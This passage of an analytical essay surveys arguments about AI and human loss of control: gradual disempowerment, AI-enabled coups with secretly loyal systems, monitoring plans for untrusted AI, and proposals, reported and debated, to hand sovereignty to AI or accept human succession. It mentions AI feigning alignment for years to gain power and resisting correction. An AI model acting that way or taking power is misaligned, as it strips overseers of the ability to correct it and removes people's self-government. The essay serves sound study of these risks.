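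The example assumes that the difference in growth lasts for decades and comes entirely from keeping people involved in decisions. Automated firms might make expensive mistakes, or customers might pay extra to deal with a person. A law could require human decisions everywhere, or a tax could cancel the three-point difference. The example also assumes that no firm copies the faster group, and copying would make human decisions disappear sooner. If the two groups are countries, a legal remedy is much harder, because a country can require human decisions at home but cannot impose them on its competitors.

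Market share is also only a rough guide to control, because people might own the automated firms, choose their directors and set their aims. The arithmetic shows that human decision-making can become less common without anyone deciding that it should. Whether people also lose control depends on what owners, voters and customers can still do.

In the example, the firms that keep people do well and lose ground only relative to their rivals. Relative disempowerment means that people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, even if they live as well as before or better. They might own better homes and get better medical care but have almost no effect on where the economy is going. Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer get the resources they need, eventually perhaps even food and shelter.

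Relative losses can turn into absolute ones if people and machines compete for something scarce. Joy quotes an early version of this argument by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robotic industries to compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford them. If people's incomes grew 2% a year while land and energy prices rose 5%, after thirty years an income would buy only 42% as much land and energy. Better technology might make energy cheap enough to prevent this, and Moravec thought governments could tax robot labour and support people "in high style", perhaps for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues are less confident because they doubt that governments would remain willing to support people. They think extinction could plausibly follow, but they would call permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe even without extinction, because humanity would have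 permanently lost its potential.

### What might prevent it

Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment", but they suggest several ways to slow it. People could get some warning by tracking how much income goes to human labour or how much of a government's decision-making AI systems do. Governments could also limit what AI systems may own or decide, require human oversight of critical decisions, and tax AI revenue to support people and subsidize their participation in important work.

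Other proposals would give people more influence instead of restraining AI. Democratic procedures could become faster and more representative. Laws and scientific results could have to be understandable to people. AI delegates might also bargain and argue on people's behalf, quickly enough to keep up with everyone else's delegates. The researchers also want a new field that studies how to align whole societies of people and AI systems, because making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

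Most of the restrictions have the same problem as the market example, because anyone who adopts them alone ends up at a disadvantage. AI delegates avoid this problem, but they give AI another role that people now fill. An old woman whose delegate negotiates her pension may get a better pension, but she has to trust the delegate much as Kaczynski's citizens trusted their machines. Measurement seems the most useful place to start, because it is relatively cheap and would help show whether the other proposals are needed.

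One of the paper's six authors went further in a 2026 essay for Imagining the Digital Future, *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*. This author wrote that humanity could lose all its power and die out, suddenly or gradually, and that this "could be more likely than not". The author called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI, saying that other measures would not reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A ban would deal with the competitive pressure directly, provided every important country kept to it.

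### Lost skills and accumulated harms

Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with collective control. Joshua Krook, an AI policy researcher, applied their idea to personal autonomy in a 2025 paper, *When Autonomy Breaks*. He expects a tipping point at which relying on human judgement, creativity, care or leadership no longer makes sense because AI is better at all of them. People would then lose skills they now take for granted, including critical thinking and the ability to look after one another. Krook thinks the greater danger is that people will become more like machines, a possibility writers often overlook when they ask whether machines will acquire human abilities.

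Krook's argument is close to Russell's, but Russell worried most about the knowledge that keeps civilization going, while Krook is concerned with abilities that people use every day. Even if a small profession preserved the knowledge needed to run power stations and hospitals, everyone else might be unable to make an important decision without asking an AI. The loss could also be hard to detect, since people would need good judgement to notice that their judgement was getting worse. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, raises a similar problem in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), asking how people would know that they had begun to lose their agency by leaving decisions to machines.

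The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a different gradual route in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, also from 2025. She contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms add up. AI-made propaganda might destroy trust while surveillance erodes rights, job losses unsettle the economy and AI-assisted hackers damage infrastructure. Each harm would make a society less able to cope with the others. A shock it could once have survived, such as a large cyberattack on power grids, might then cause an irreversible collapse.

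Kasirzadeh's route requires much less capable AI, because systems that spread lies and find flaws in software could do this kind of damage without being able to replace workers or officials. Her account also ends with a civilization that breaks down, whereas the one Kulveit and colleagues describe might go on working very well after people have lost control of it. Spare power lines and better computer security would help against Kasirzadeh's accumulation of harms, but they would do little to keep people in charge of a prosperous economy that no longer needed them.

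The idea had reached a general audience by 19 October 2026, when CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* reported that researchers wanted people to start preparing for gradual disempowerment. One of them called it "a civilization-scale problem". Jay Chooi, who runs Robocurve, a company that evaluates the role of robots in the workplace, put it at "the very top" of his list of concerns. He said many people felt powerless because solving the problem would take effort from the whole of society.

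Landymore (2026), in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, linked the story to everyday behaviour the next day. He wrote that some people now mockingly call colleagues who let AI plan and do everything "meat proxies", and that an AI's directions had left hikers stranded on a dangerous mountain. These examples fit Krook's argument better than the one about institutions. A hiker who trusts bad directions has used poor judgement but has not lost a vote or a livelihood, and can navigate without AI next time.

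### Whether aligned AI would warn people

If AI systems were aligned and much wiser than people, they could presumably foresee disempowerment and warn people about it. A citizen could ask an AI adviser which policies would keep people in control, and a government could ask for a plan. On this view, gradual disempowerment is mostly the result of bad advice or inattention, and good AI would fix both. People disagree on this point in the discussion around *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a post about the paper by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. One view is that technical alignment is necessary, but that nobody knows what to do even if it fully succeeds. A reader who disagreed pointed to corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it, as directly relevant to this danger.

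Kulveit and colleagues reply that people might notice what was happening but fail to coordinate to stop it. Duvenaud made the same case in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, arguing that people could lose control of the future even if every AI faithfully pursued its operator's goals. He put the probability of "doom", meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80% by 2100. That figure is his personal judgement and cannot be calculated from the argument.

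The market example shows how honest advice could fail to prevent a loss of control. Suppose the director of a firm that keeps people in every decision asks an aligned adviser whether to automate. The adviser explains that people will probably lose control of the economy if all firms automate, but that if this firm alone refuses, it will fall behind its competitors and the economy will end up much the same. The director understands the danger and automates anyway. Directors of other firms get the same advice and do the same, though all of them might have preferred that nobody automate.

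People do sometimes escape from such traps, usually by making a rule that binds everyone. The objection is strongest here, because AI advisers could do more than warn people. They could draft an agreement, find terms that each side would accept, and check whether anyone was cheating. If people asked for that help while they still had the power to enforce a rule, aligned AI might make gradual disempowerment much easier to prevent. The pessimistic view therefore depends a good deal on timing, and on the expectation that companies and governments that profit from automation will weaken or delay the rule.

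The objection also assumes that the AI advisers work for everyone. An AI aligned with its operator will help a company president cut jobs, or a minister hold fewer elections, as readily as it helps a citizen who wants to stop them. If a few people control the most capable systems, they will get the best advice on how to keep that control.

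## The view that a few people would rule through AI

An AI system that obeys its operator could still end collective control if the operator is a president, a general or the head of an AI company. Writers who fear this think most people will lose control to other people, who will no longer need anyone's cooperation to stay in power.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most direct case in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they start from the fact that rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse to help, but they focus mainly on people who would deliberately use AI to seize power.

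This check worked in South Korea in December 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but legislators got in and voted to lift it within hours. The Constitutional Court later gave part of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

A robot soldier might not be half-hearted. The argument runs:

1. Seizing and keeping power takes the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse.
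2. AI systems could eventually do the work of soldiers, officials and most other workers.
3. Whoever builds or commands those systems could make them loyal to a few people, or to one.
4. Those few could then take power without persuading anyone else, and keep it without anyone else's consent.

Davidson and colleagues name three risk factors. The first is that leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal to them alone. A president already has lawful authority over the army and could present replacing soldiers with AI as a way to save money or lives. The second is secret loyalty, where people inside an AI company build systems that appear to serve their users but serve someone else. The third is exclusive access, where a few people in a company or government might have systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

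The risk of exclusive access depends heavily on how fast AI improves, because one project would have to get well ahead of the others. Replacing soldiers and officials with AI does not require such a lead. An army could replace its soldiers over twenty years by buying ordinary equipment from ordinary suppliers, and each purchase would leave slightly fewer people who could refuse an order.

Constitutions offer limited protection against a few people ruling through AI. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, points out that democracies prevent coups mostly through legitimacy, professional norms and the number of people who can block a decision. These safeguards all depend on plotters needing many other people to cooperate. That need was not designed as a safeguard, so no one is responsible for maintaining it.

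### Power without a coup

Hadshar also describes a version in which nobody breaks the law. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice, she imagined an America that still holds elections. The candidate who promises the best material benefits wins, and voters are content because they are getting richer, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what everyone else reads and believes. Existing checks and balances developed over centuries to restrain people working at human speed, so a committee that needs six weeks to arrange a hearing can do little about a plan that an AI workforce carries out in an afternoon.

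The oligarchs in Hadshar's scenario still keep voters comfortable. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) explains why rulers might stop doing so. Drago and Laine argue that states and companies invest in ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten the powerful through votes or revolt. AI that replaces human work would remove the first reason and might weaken the second. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of governments funded by oil or minerals to neglect their citizens.

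Drago and Laine expect companies to automate from the bottom up. A firm first stops hiring junior staff because an AI system does the same work for perhaps $10,000 a year. Later it dismisses its existing junior staff, then its managers, and eventually the board may decide that the chief executive is slowing the company down too. Drago and Laine call this last stage their most speculative. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied only 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country, so a steep rise in that share would be an early sign that the intelligence curse was beginning.

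A government might spend $100,000 on a child's education and later collect an extra $150,000 in tax from the skilled adult. If a machine does the adult's job instead, the government collects no extra tax, and funding the school becomes charity. Parents might still want human teachers, but Drago and Laine argue that this demand will not help if nobody has a reason to fund the school.

Governments spend a great deal on people who will never repay them, including pensioners and the severely disabled, partly because voters insist. The curse would therefore take hold only if people's votes lost their influence along with their work, and Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can overcome it, as Norway's did with oil. They go beyond Kulveit and colleagues by naming winners. Land, energy, chips and control of AI would keep their value when talent did not, so people who owned those things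 at the start might own them permanently, with no way for a gifted outsider to rise.

### How far concentration has gone

The AI industry already depends on very few companies. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Nvidia accounted for 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 88% of the language-model services that businesses connect to their own software. Models that anyone can download spread control less than they seem to, because running them on a large scale requires the same scarce hardware.

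Still, Nvidia cannot tax, arrest or conscript anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that concentration alone does not show that people would be permanently disempowered, and that anyone who predicts this must explain why the available remedies would fail. *AI-enabled coups* offers an explanation for the worst case: courts need someone to enforce their rulings, and by then the enforcers might be machines that obey the ruler.

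Correction can also weaken much earlier. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems across political regimes and found that the features that help authoritarian rule are not limited to autocracies. These features include excessive reliance on automation, centralized personal data and gaps in oversight, and they do not require especially advanced or accurate AI.

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026), estimates a probability of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. If the chance of both is 60%, the figure falls to about 14%. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected leader who teams up with a leading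 AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The percentages come from gut estimates and a simple model, so the ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the numbers. The ranking suggests that a government that takes AI away from private companies to make it safe may be moving it closer to the people most likely to seize power with it.

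### Whether the elite would keep its place

Drago and Laine expect people to stay in charge of the most powerful organizations "at least for a while". Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, doubted that the rich would be safe at all. Pueyo imagined superintelligence arriving in an economy with almost no political limits on markets, after engineers had solved the technical side of alignment. Firms grow mainly out of the earnings they keep, which in simplified form are

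retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − taxes.

Competition favours firms that cut their costs, which include payments to owners as well as wages. If a firm earns 10% a year on its capital and pays 4% to its shareholders, it grows at 6%. A rival that starts at the same size and pays its shareholders nothing grows at 10%, and will be twice as large after about nineteen years.

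Owners have traditionally done some work for their profits by deciding where to invest capital. Pueyo noted that automated systems already determined between half and two thirds of American share trading. Once machines chose investments and managed companies better than people did, anyone still drawing profits would be "parasitic", and Pueyo thought a competitive economy was unlikely to support them for long. Pueyo found this hopeful because the rich, who can buy protection from most environmental and social disasters, would have a selfish reason to join everyone else in changing the system if they could not escape this one. Pueyo wanted degrowth, a deliberate move to a smaller economy with more sharing and less competition.

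But owners do not have to be useful if the machines obey them and the police protect their property. Someone would also have to set up the firms that pay no one, and few shareholders would vote for that. Pueyo's argument applies better to investors in a fiercely competitive market than to a dictator who has eliminated all competitors. Even if the argument is right, everyone else might lose control to the elite long before the elite lost it to machines.

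### Guarding against AI and guarding against its owners

*Extreme power concentration* reproduces Davidson's point that an AI-enabled coup and an AI takeover are nearly the same scenario. In both, people develop superhuman AI, and it seizes power. In a takeover, the AI is misaligned and seizes power for itself, whereas in a coup it does so for the small group that controls it.

The precautions can still conflict. Suppose a government that fears a takeover moves all advanced AI into one guarded site, makes the systems obey a short list of officials and keeps their abilities secret. This makes the systems less likely to escape or disobey and harder for terrorists to steal, but it gives whoever controls the list exclusive access to them. If the government instead spreads the same systems among thousands of firms, no official has that advantage, but one reckless firm might cause a catastrophe,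 and nobody could easily stop all the firms.

In 2026 this view became a criticism of the AI companies themselves. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepted that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons or launch cyberattacks, and called the wish to centralize access understandable. But he objected that a handful of private companies were coming to decide, "in the name of safety", who may work on the most advanced AI and what the public may see of it. In August, Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* that Altman, who runs one of those companies, also feared that control of AI could end up in too few hands.

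The same conflict arises over what alignment should mean. Borretti (2026), in *Possible Futures*, distinguishes intent alignment, where an AI does only what its operator would approve of, from value alignment, where it follows an impersonal system of values. In his scheme, intent alignment leads to a world state if there is one superintelligence, to concentrated power if there are a few, and to what he calls "MAD World" if there are many. Value alignment leads to a singleton. An AI with good values might refuse to help a tyrant, but it might also refuse correction from anyone, which is what people who fear a takeover most want to avoid. Some supporters of handover argue that AI systems should hold power themselves because of the danger of human tyrants.

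*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, found eight speakers who held that the danger comes from human misuse rather than from AI acting for itself. Some of the disagreement it describes is about whether misuse replaces the danger from autonomous AI or adds to it. A good reason to think it adds comes from a contributor to the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, who argued that people attempting such a coup would have to trust their AI systems and could not easily use other people to keep those systems in check. If the systems were secretly misaligned, the plotters would have removed the soldiers and officials who might have stopped the AI. Keeping people in armies and ministries therefore protects against both dangers, while making AI more obedient to whoever is in command protects only against AI acting for itself.

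### Rival systems and machines that obey the law

Many proposed safeguards are meant to prevent any one person or group from controlling all the capable AI. Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to share their most advanced systems with several independent bodies, and governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. *Extreme power concentration* applies James Madison's idea that ambition should counteract ambition, and suggests building AI systems with different allegiances to check one another. If a legislature and an opposition party had AI advisers as capable as the president's, they could at least notice a plot in time to object.

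Rival AI systems would not do much to prevent rule by a few people if the systems' owners joined forces, and nonplus considers an alliance between a president and the leading AI company one of the two most likely routes to such rule. Competition between AI systems could also speed up the replacement of people, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, and wide access to AI makes it easier for a small group to use it for an attack. Drago and Laine therefore want to strengthen defences against such attacks, which would also weaken the case for centralizing AI. They also want to spread AI that makes people more capable rather than redundant, and to make institutions more democratic. Their plan is a sensible way to ease the conflict between widening access and preventing attacks, but it works only if the defences are ready before the dangerous abilities spread.

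Another reply is to make AI systems obey the law rather than whoever gives the orders. A robot soldier would then refuse to arrest legislators, as a good human soldier should. Davidson and colleagues propose that developers forbid their systems from assisting a coup, enforce the rule even against their own executives, and let outsiders inspect the systems for secret loyalties. They also want governments to adopt principles for government use of advanced AI and to oversee the companies that develop it.

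A law-abiding AI would be little use against a ruler who could rewrite the law, or against Hadshar's oligarchs, who need not break it. It would also have to decide what the law requires when a president and a court disagree. People who fear an AI takeover may worry about machines that refuse orders on their own judgement. One way to reassure them is to build systems that can refuse to take part but never resist shutdown or retraining. A president could then retrain any AI soldiers that refused, unless retraining needed the consent of several people with different interests. *Extreme power concentration* recommends such shared authorization for consequential actions, along with audits that would expose attempts to seize power.

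The simplest safeguard is to keep people in positions where their refusal to follow an order could make a difference. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will conclude that faster and perhaps cheaper AI should replace human operators, and asks whether AI that controls dangerous weapons could allow for human disobedience. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm and reported it as one, though his computers rated the warning highly reliable. The paper suggests that each country may have reason to insist that its enemies keep people in command of their forces. A country that kept people in command while its enemies did not would risk having the slower army, so both sides would need a way to check each other's compliance.

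## The view that control should be handed to AI

Some people who fear both human tyrants and uncontrolled AI conclude that a trustworthy AI would be the safest ruler. They support a handover, but only after people have established that the AI systems can be trusted. Like Bostrom and MIRI, they tend to think that a superintelligence could take control without people's consent. They would rather decide which system rules, and on what terms, while people still have a say.

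### Mind children and extrapolated wishes

One of the oldest images of this view comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. They would learn from people at first, then outgrow them and inherit civilization. Moravec expected a "postbiological" world and did not regard it as a defeat. He thought people could join it, and imagined a robot surgeon replacing a patient's brain with a computer simulation, one layer at a time, while the patient stayed awake. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, used the same image in a 1994 essay for *Scientific American*, writing that robots would inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children".

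Parents often hope that their children will surpass them, and a father may be delighted to leave the family firm to a more capable daughter. But he knows what she is like, because she grew up with human needs and in human company, and the firm is his to give. Researchers who built an AI to succeed humanity would also be giving away what belongs to everyone else.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, was meant to keep programmers from choosing humanity's future and rival groups from fighting over whose values a superintelligence would serve. The AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together, and would act on that. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man may choose one of two boxes. He wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that gives him box B overrides his request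 to get him what he wants.

The AI would predict what everyone would want if they were better informed. It would act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted or where the prediction was too uncertain. Yudkowsky also wanted it to need less agreement to rule something out than to bring it about. Nobody would give the AI orders, but he thought humankind would still control its own destiny because the AI's aims would come from human wishes.

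An AI could be designed to do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Whether that leaves people in control depends on how much their better-informed selves may differ from them. In 1700, such an AI might have abolished slavery against the will of most voters, on the grounds that they would have condemned it if they had understood it better. But someone who had thought for a thousand years might also want things that the original person would find repellent. One proposed fix is for the AI to work out what the wiser self would do to help the present one, and to act only if many separately simulated versions agree. People would still have to trust the AI to report the answer accurately. Yudkowsky's institute now campaigns for a worldwide halt to advanced AI development, because it thinks nobody can reliably give an AI any goal, let alone this one.

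### Government as a service

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog *Astral Codex Ten* has many readers in Silicon Valley, defended handing control to AI in an October 2026 essay titled "Against Against Handover". He treats the state as a provider of services that machines, as with any other service, may one day provide better. If an AI court gave fairer verdicts in a day than a human court gives in two years, few litigants would choose to wait for a human judge.

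*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that supporters make a similar argument about self-driving cars. They say that once statistics show these cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, if at all. By the same reasoning, if AI could cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, it would be irrational or even unethical not to let it take over.

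The comparison with cars works best for tasks with an agreed measure of success. Everyone wants fewer road deaths, and the passenger still chooses the destination. Citizens disagree about how much tax to pay and how many immigrants to admit, and deciding such questions is a large part of what governments do. An AI that ran the tax office flawlessly would not necessarily be better than voters at deciding what the taxes should pay for. The argument therefore supports automating government offices much more strongly than it supports transferring final authority.

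Alexander's essay distinguishes five versions of handover, whose names suggest how each would divide authority. "Kemalist AI" recalls the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and forced out elected governments several times. A similar AI would let people elect governments and pass laws, but would step in if a government attacked the constitution. "President Claude", named after Anthropic's AI model, would run the executive. People could keep a legislature, courts and elections, but would give up daily command of the ministries and the army. In a "Parliament of Angels", AI systems would also make the laws, so people would have influence mainly through the systems that represented them.

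Political philosophers use "Night Watchman" for a state that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. An AI in that role would leave people free to organize most of life as they liked, but they could not overrule its use of force. In the last version, "God", people would keep only what the AI chose to leave them. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes Alexander as writing that if people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose humanity's direction. Alexander suggests telling it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo thinks he favours this version, but she is not certain she has understood him.

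Someone could want an AI to guard the constitution but be horrified by the idea of a godlike AI. Proposals for handing control to AI also differ in whether people could dismiss it. If voters could remove an AI president at the next election, they would only have delegated power, as they do to human presidents. It is harder to give people a way to remove a constitutional guardian, because an aspiring dictator would start by using it.

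### The transfer in *AI 2040*

The most detailed plan for a transfer is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published on 9 July 2026. They expect the current race between AI companies to end badly even if the companies align their systems, because a tiny group, or one person, would then command the world's only army of superintelligences. Their scenario describes what they think governments should do instead, which they call Plan A. They do not predict that governments will do it.

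In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing. They move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both sides can inspect, make AI research public and raise their limits on AI ability at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they pause development when systems are about as able as the greatest human geniuses. According to Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), billions of these systems would then spend about ten years working on alignment and other problems. Around 2040, once people were very certain that the systems were fully aligned, governments would give them the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the "policy layer".

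An American president or a Chinese leader would still make day-to-day decisions, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles. If someone attempted a coup and tried to launch them for no reason, the AI would refuse. Its role would be much closer to that of the Kemalist guardian than to that of God. Somebody would still have to decide where policy ends and sovereignty begins. A president who postponed an election during an epidemic might be protecting the public or starting a coup. If people disagreed about which, the AI would make the final decision because it controlled the missiles.

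Superintelligences would later help to plan humanity's future "in consultation with human governments". In the scenario they arrive in 2040, soon after the transfer, but Alexander says this timing is only for the sake of the story. If the AI systems said they needed until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, he would give them that long. People would then rely on AI systems to tell them when to create even more powerful ones.

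Alexander's reason for transferring power at all is that people are dangerous too. They start nuclear wars, cheat on treaties and attempt coups. The longer they work on alignment before a handover, the smaller the risk from AI becomes, but the more time they have to cause some other catastrophe. Invented numbers show how these risks trade off. Suppose that a handover today would have a 40% chance of ending in disaster, and that research halves this chance every five years. Suppose also that people in charge have a 0.5% chance each year of causing an equally bad disaster themselves. If they wait *t* years and then hand over, the chance of avoiding disaster is

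0.995^*t* × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5^(*t*/5)).

This gives a 60% chance of avoiding disaster with an immediate handover, about 88% after eighteen years and 78% after fifty, so the calculation favours waiting, but not indefinitely. If people could make their own rule safer, for example through arms control that cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, the best time would be about twenty-nine years away, and even a century's delay would leave a 90% chance. The calculation also assumes that an AI that starts out aligned stays safe forever, and that people lose nothing of value when they stop ruling themselves.

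### Consent and proof of benevolence

Ruxandra Teslo, a science writer, published a criticism of handing control to AI on 11 November. She found it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or at what point most of humanity would consent to it.

*AI 2040* offers a partial reply. Under its plan, the transfer of control would come after more than a decade of public research, and elected governments would make some of the decisions. Each country could give its AI systems its own values, or leave that to companies and individuals, and the systems would bargain with one another over conflicts. The public would have far more chance to consent than if one company built a superintelligence in secret. But only the United States and China would really decide. Other countries would share the wealth and join as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", so a voter in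 India or Nigeria would have very little say. Voters everywhere would also rely on AI advisers to judge whether the plan was working, and those advisers might belong to the same family of systems that stood to gain power.

Yudkowsky's proposal suggests another reply, that people would agree to a handover if they fully understood it. Surgeons reason this way when they operate on an unconscious patient, but the justification is weaker when the people affected can be asked.

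Teslo also doubted that anyone could ever determine that an AI was benevolent. Alexander's condition that people must first be satisfied of this does not explain how they could be, but Plan A goes further. Alexander admits that the plan has "a sort of bootstraps problem", because people would use AI systems they did not yet trust to find out how to make AI trustworthy. Plan A would therefore start with safeguards that do not depend on trusting the systems. They would work in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying one out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor them, and people would read their written reasoning. Researchers would also deliberately build some misaligned systems, under tight control, to see what they could do. In the best case, this work would produce a new, more mathematical kind of AI that people could prove was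 aligned, or at least willing to accept correction.

These precautions might well make the research safe. They are weaker evidence of how a system would behave once it controlled the missiles, because an AI that wanted power would have good reason to work honestly for ten years if that was how to get it. Omohundro's chess robot similarly accepted reprogramming when resistance was unlikely to succeed. A proof that the system was aligned would be better evidence, but only if people had defined alignment correctly. Supporters can fairly answer that nobody proves that human leaders are benevolent either, and that several of them already command nuclear weapons. But human leaders grow old, and they depend on other people to carry out their orders.

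### Successionism

Supporters of handover want people to survive and live well under AI. Successionists think it would be acceptable, or even good, for machines to replace humanity altogether if the machines were better than people. Moravec's image of machines as "mind children" appeals to both groups, because parents may hope that their children will look after them, or may just want to leave them the world.

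Teslo does not think successionism is common, but she has overheard people say that all humans could disappear if something better took their place. Her main example is Ginevra Lily Davis's essay "The Silicon Man", which describes humanity as an intermediate step, or "bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer by loading a much larger one and then has nothing left to do. Teslo says that Elon Musk became interested in AI to fight the successionism of Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. But Musk has since called the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

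Mills reports that Musk has also said people will become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives, while backing technology to link brains with computers so that people can keep some advantage. The pet comparison suggests that people could still have pleasant lives after losing control, whereas the bootloader comparison does not imply that anyone would look after them once their job is done.

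The philosopher Émile Torres argues that successionism amounts to support for human extinction. According to Torres, adherents who promise that "humanity" will live on are stretching the word to include machines that descend from us only figuratively. Torres also doubts that our species would last long beside such successors. That doubt would apply to handover too if alignment failed. If alignment succeeded, the AI would protect people because they wanted to live, so handover would be very different from successionism.

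Some critics object to both views for similar reasons. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) wrote that Musk's remark and Alexander's God gave him the same feeling as a talk he had attended, whose slides were full of words Claude had obviously written.

### The quarrel among the AI companies

In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and that the view is even more common inside AI companies. The estimate is hard to interpret because support for a Night Watchman is very different from support for God, and because some apparent supporters are merely resigned to handover. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that permanent rule by an AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed, and that AI rule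 was much better than everyone dying.

The dispute became one between companies on 25 November, when Axios published Mills's report. Her sources said that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI, and that executives elsewhere were pushing back. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has proposed an alternative and calls the expectation of a handover a "silent consensus". He told Mills that this expectation was extremely common in AI safety circles, though not everyone who held it thought a handover would be good.

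Anthropic disputed the report's account of its aims. A spokesperson told Mills that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had often argued in public for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Axios stood by its reporting.

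Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern, which he called "a terrible idea", and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thought using AI for such tasks could save many lives, but that companies might need to slow some uses while people adjusted to losing jobs, and to limit how independently AI builds the next generation of AI (Constantin, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, 2026). That last limit is already relevant to his own company, Anthropic, which said Claude wrote over 90% of its code in September (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026).

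Most of the earlier remarks that Mills collected fit Amodei's distinction. In February, for example, Amodei said society would want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI, and he has also said that people should stay in charge of many things even if they make worse decisions. A passage in his 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, is the hardest to fit. It describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, with judgements that might derive from human values. Still, deciding who gets what is one of the main things governments do, so an AI that did this would also be governing. The Straits Times noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

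Connor Williams, writing on 5 December, did not believe the denial. He argued that readers could reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic had been much more explicit. He also said that effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, was influential at Anthropic, and that handover was a mainstream view within the movement. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) had reached the opposite conclusion a day earlier in *Being Against Handoverism*. He judged the denial consistent with everything he knew Amodei to have said in public. The closest he found to contrary evidence was a 2023 slide that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and he doubted that the company had fully approved the slide.

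The companies' public positions are closer than the quarrel suggests. Castro reports that Altman, like Amodei, has called handing control to AI a "terrible idea". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) says that Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, agreed with him on this point. Everyone involved also had a commercial reason to reassure the public. Anthropic had first sold shares on the stock market only a week earlier.

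### Whether there is a better plan

Mowshowitz sums up the AI companies' position as "The Plan is No Plan". He thinks most AI leaders know that people do not want a handover, but have nothing better to offer. As far as he can tell, every alternative except not building superintelligent AI is either worse or too unstable to last.

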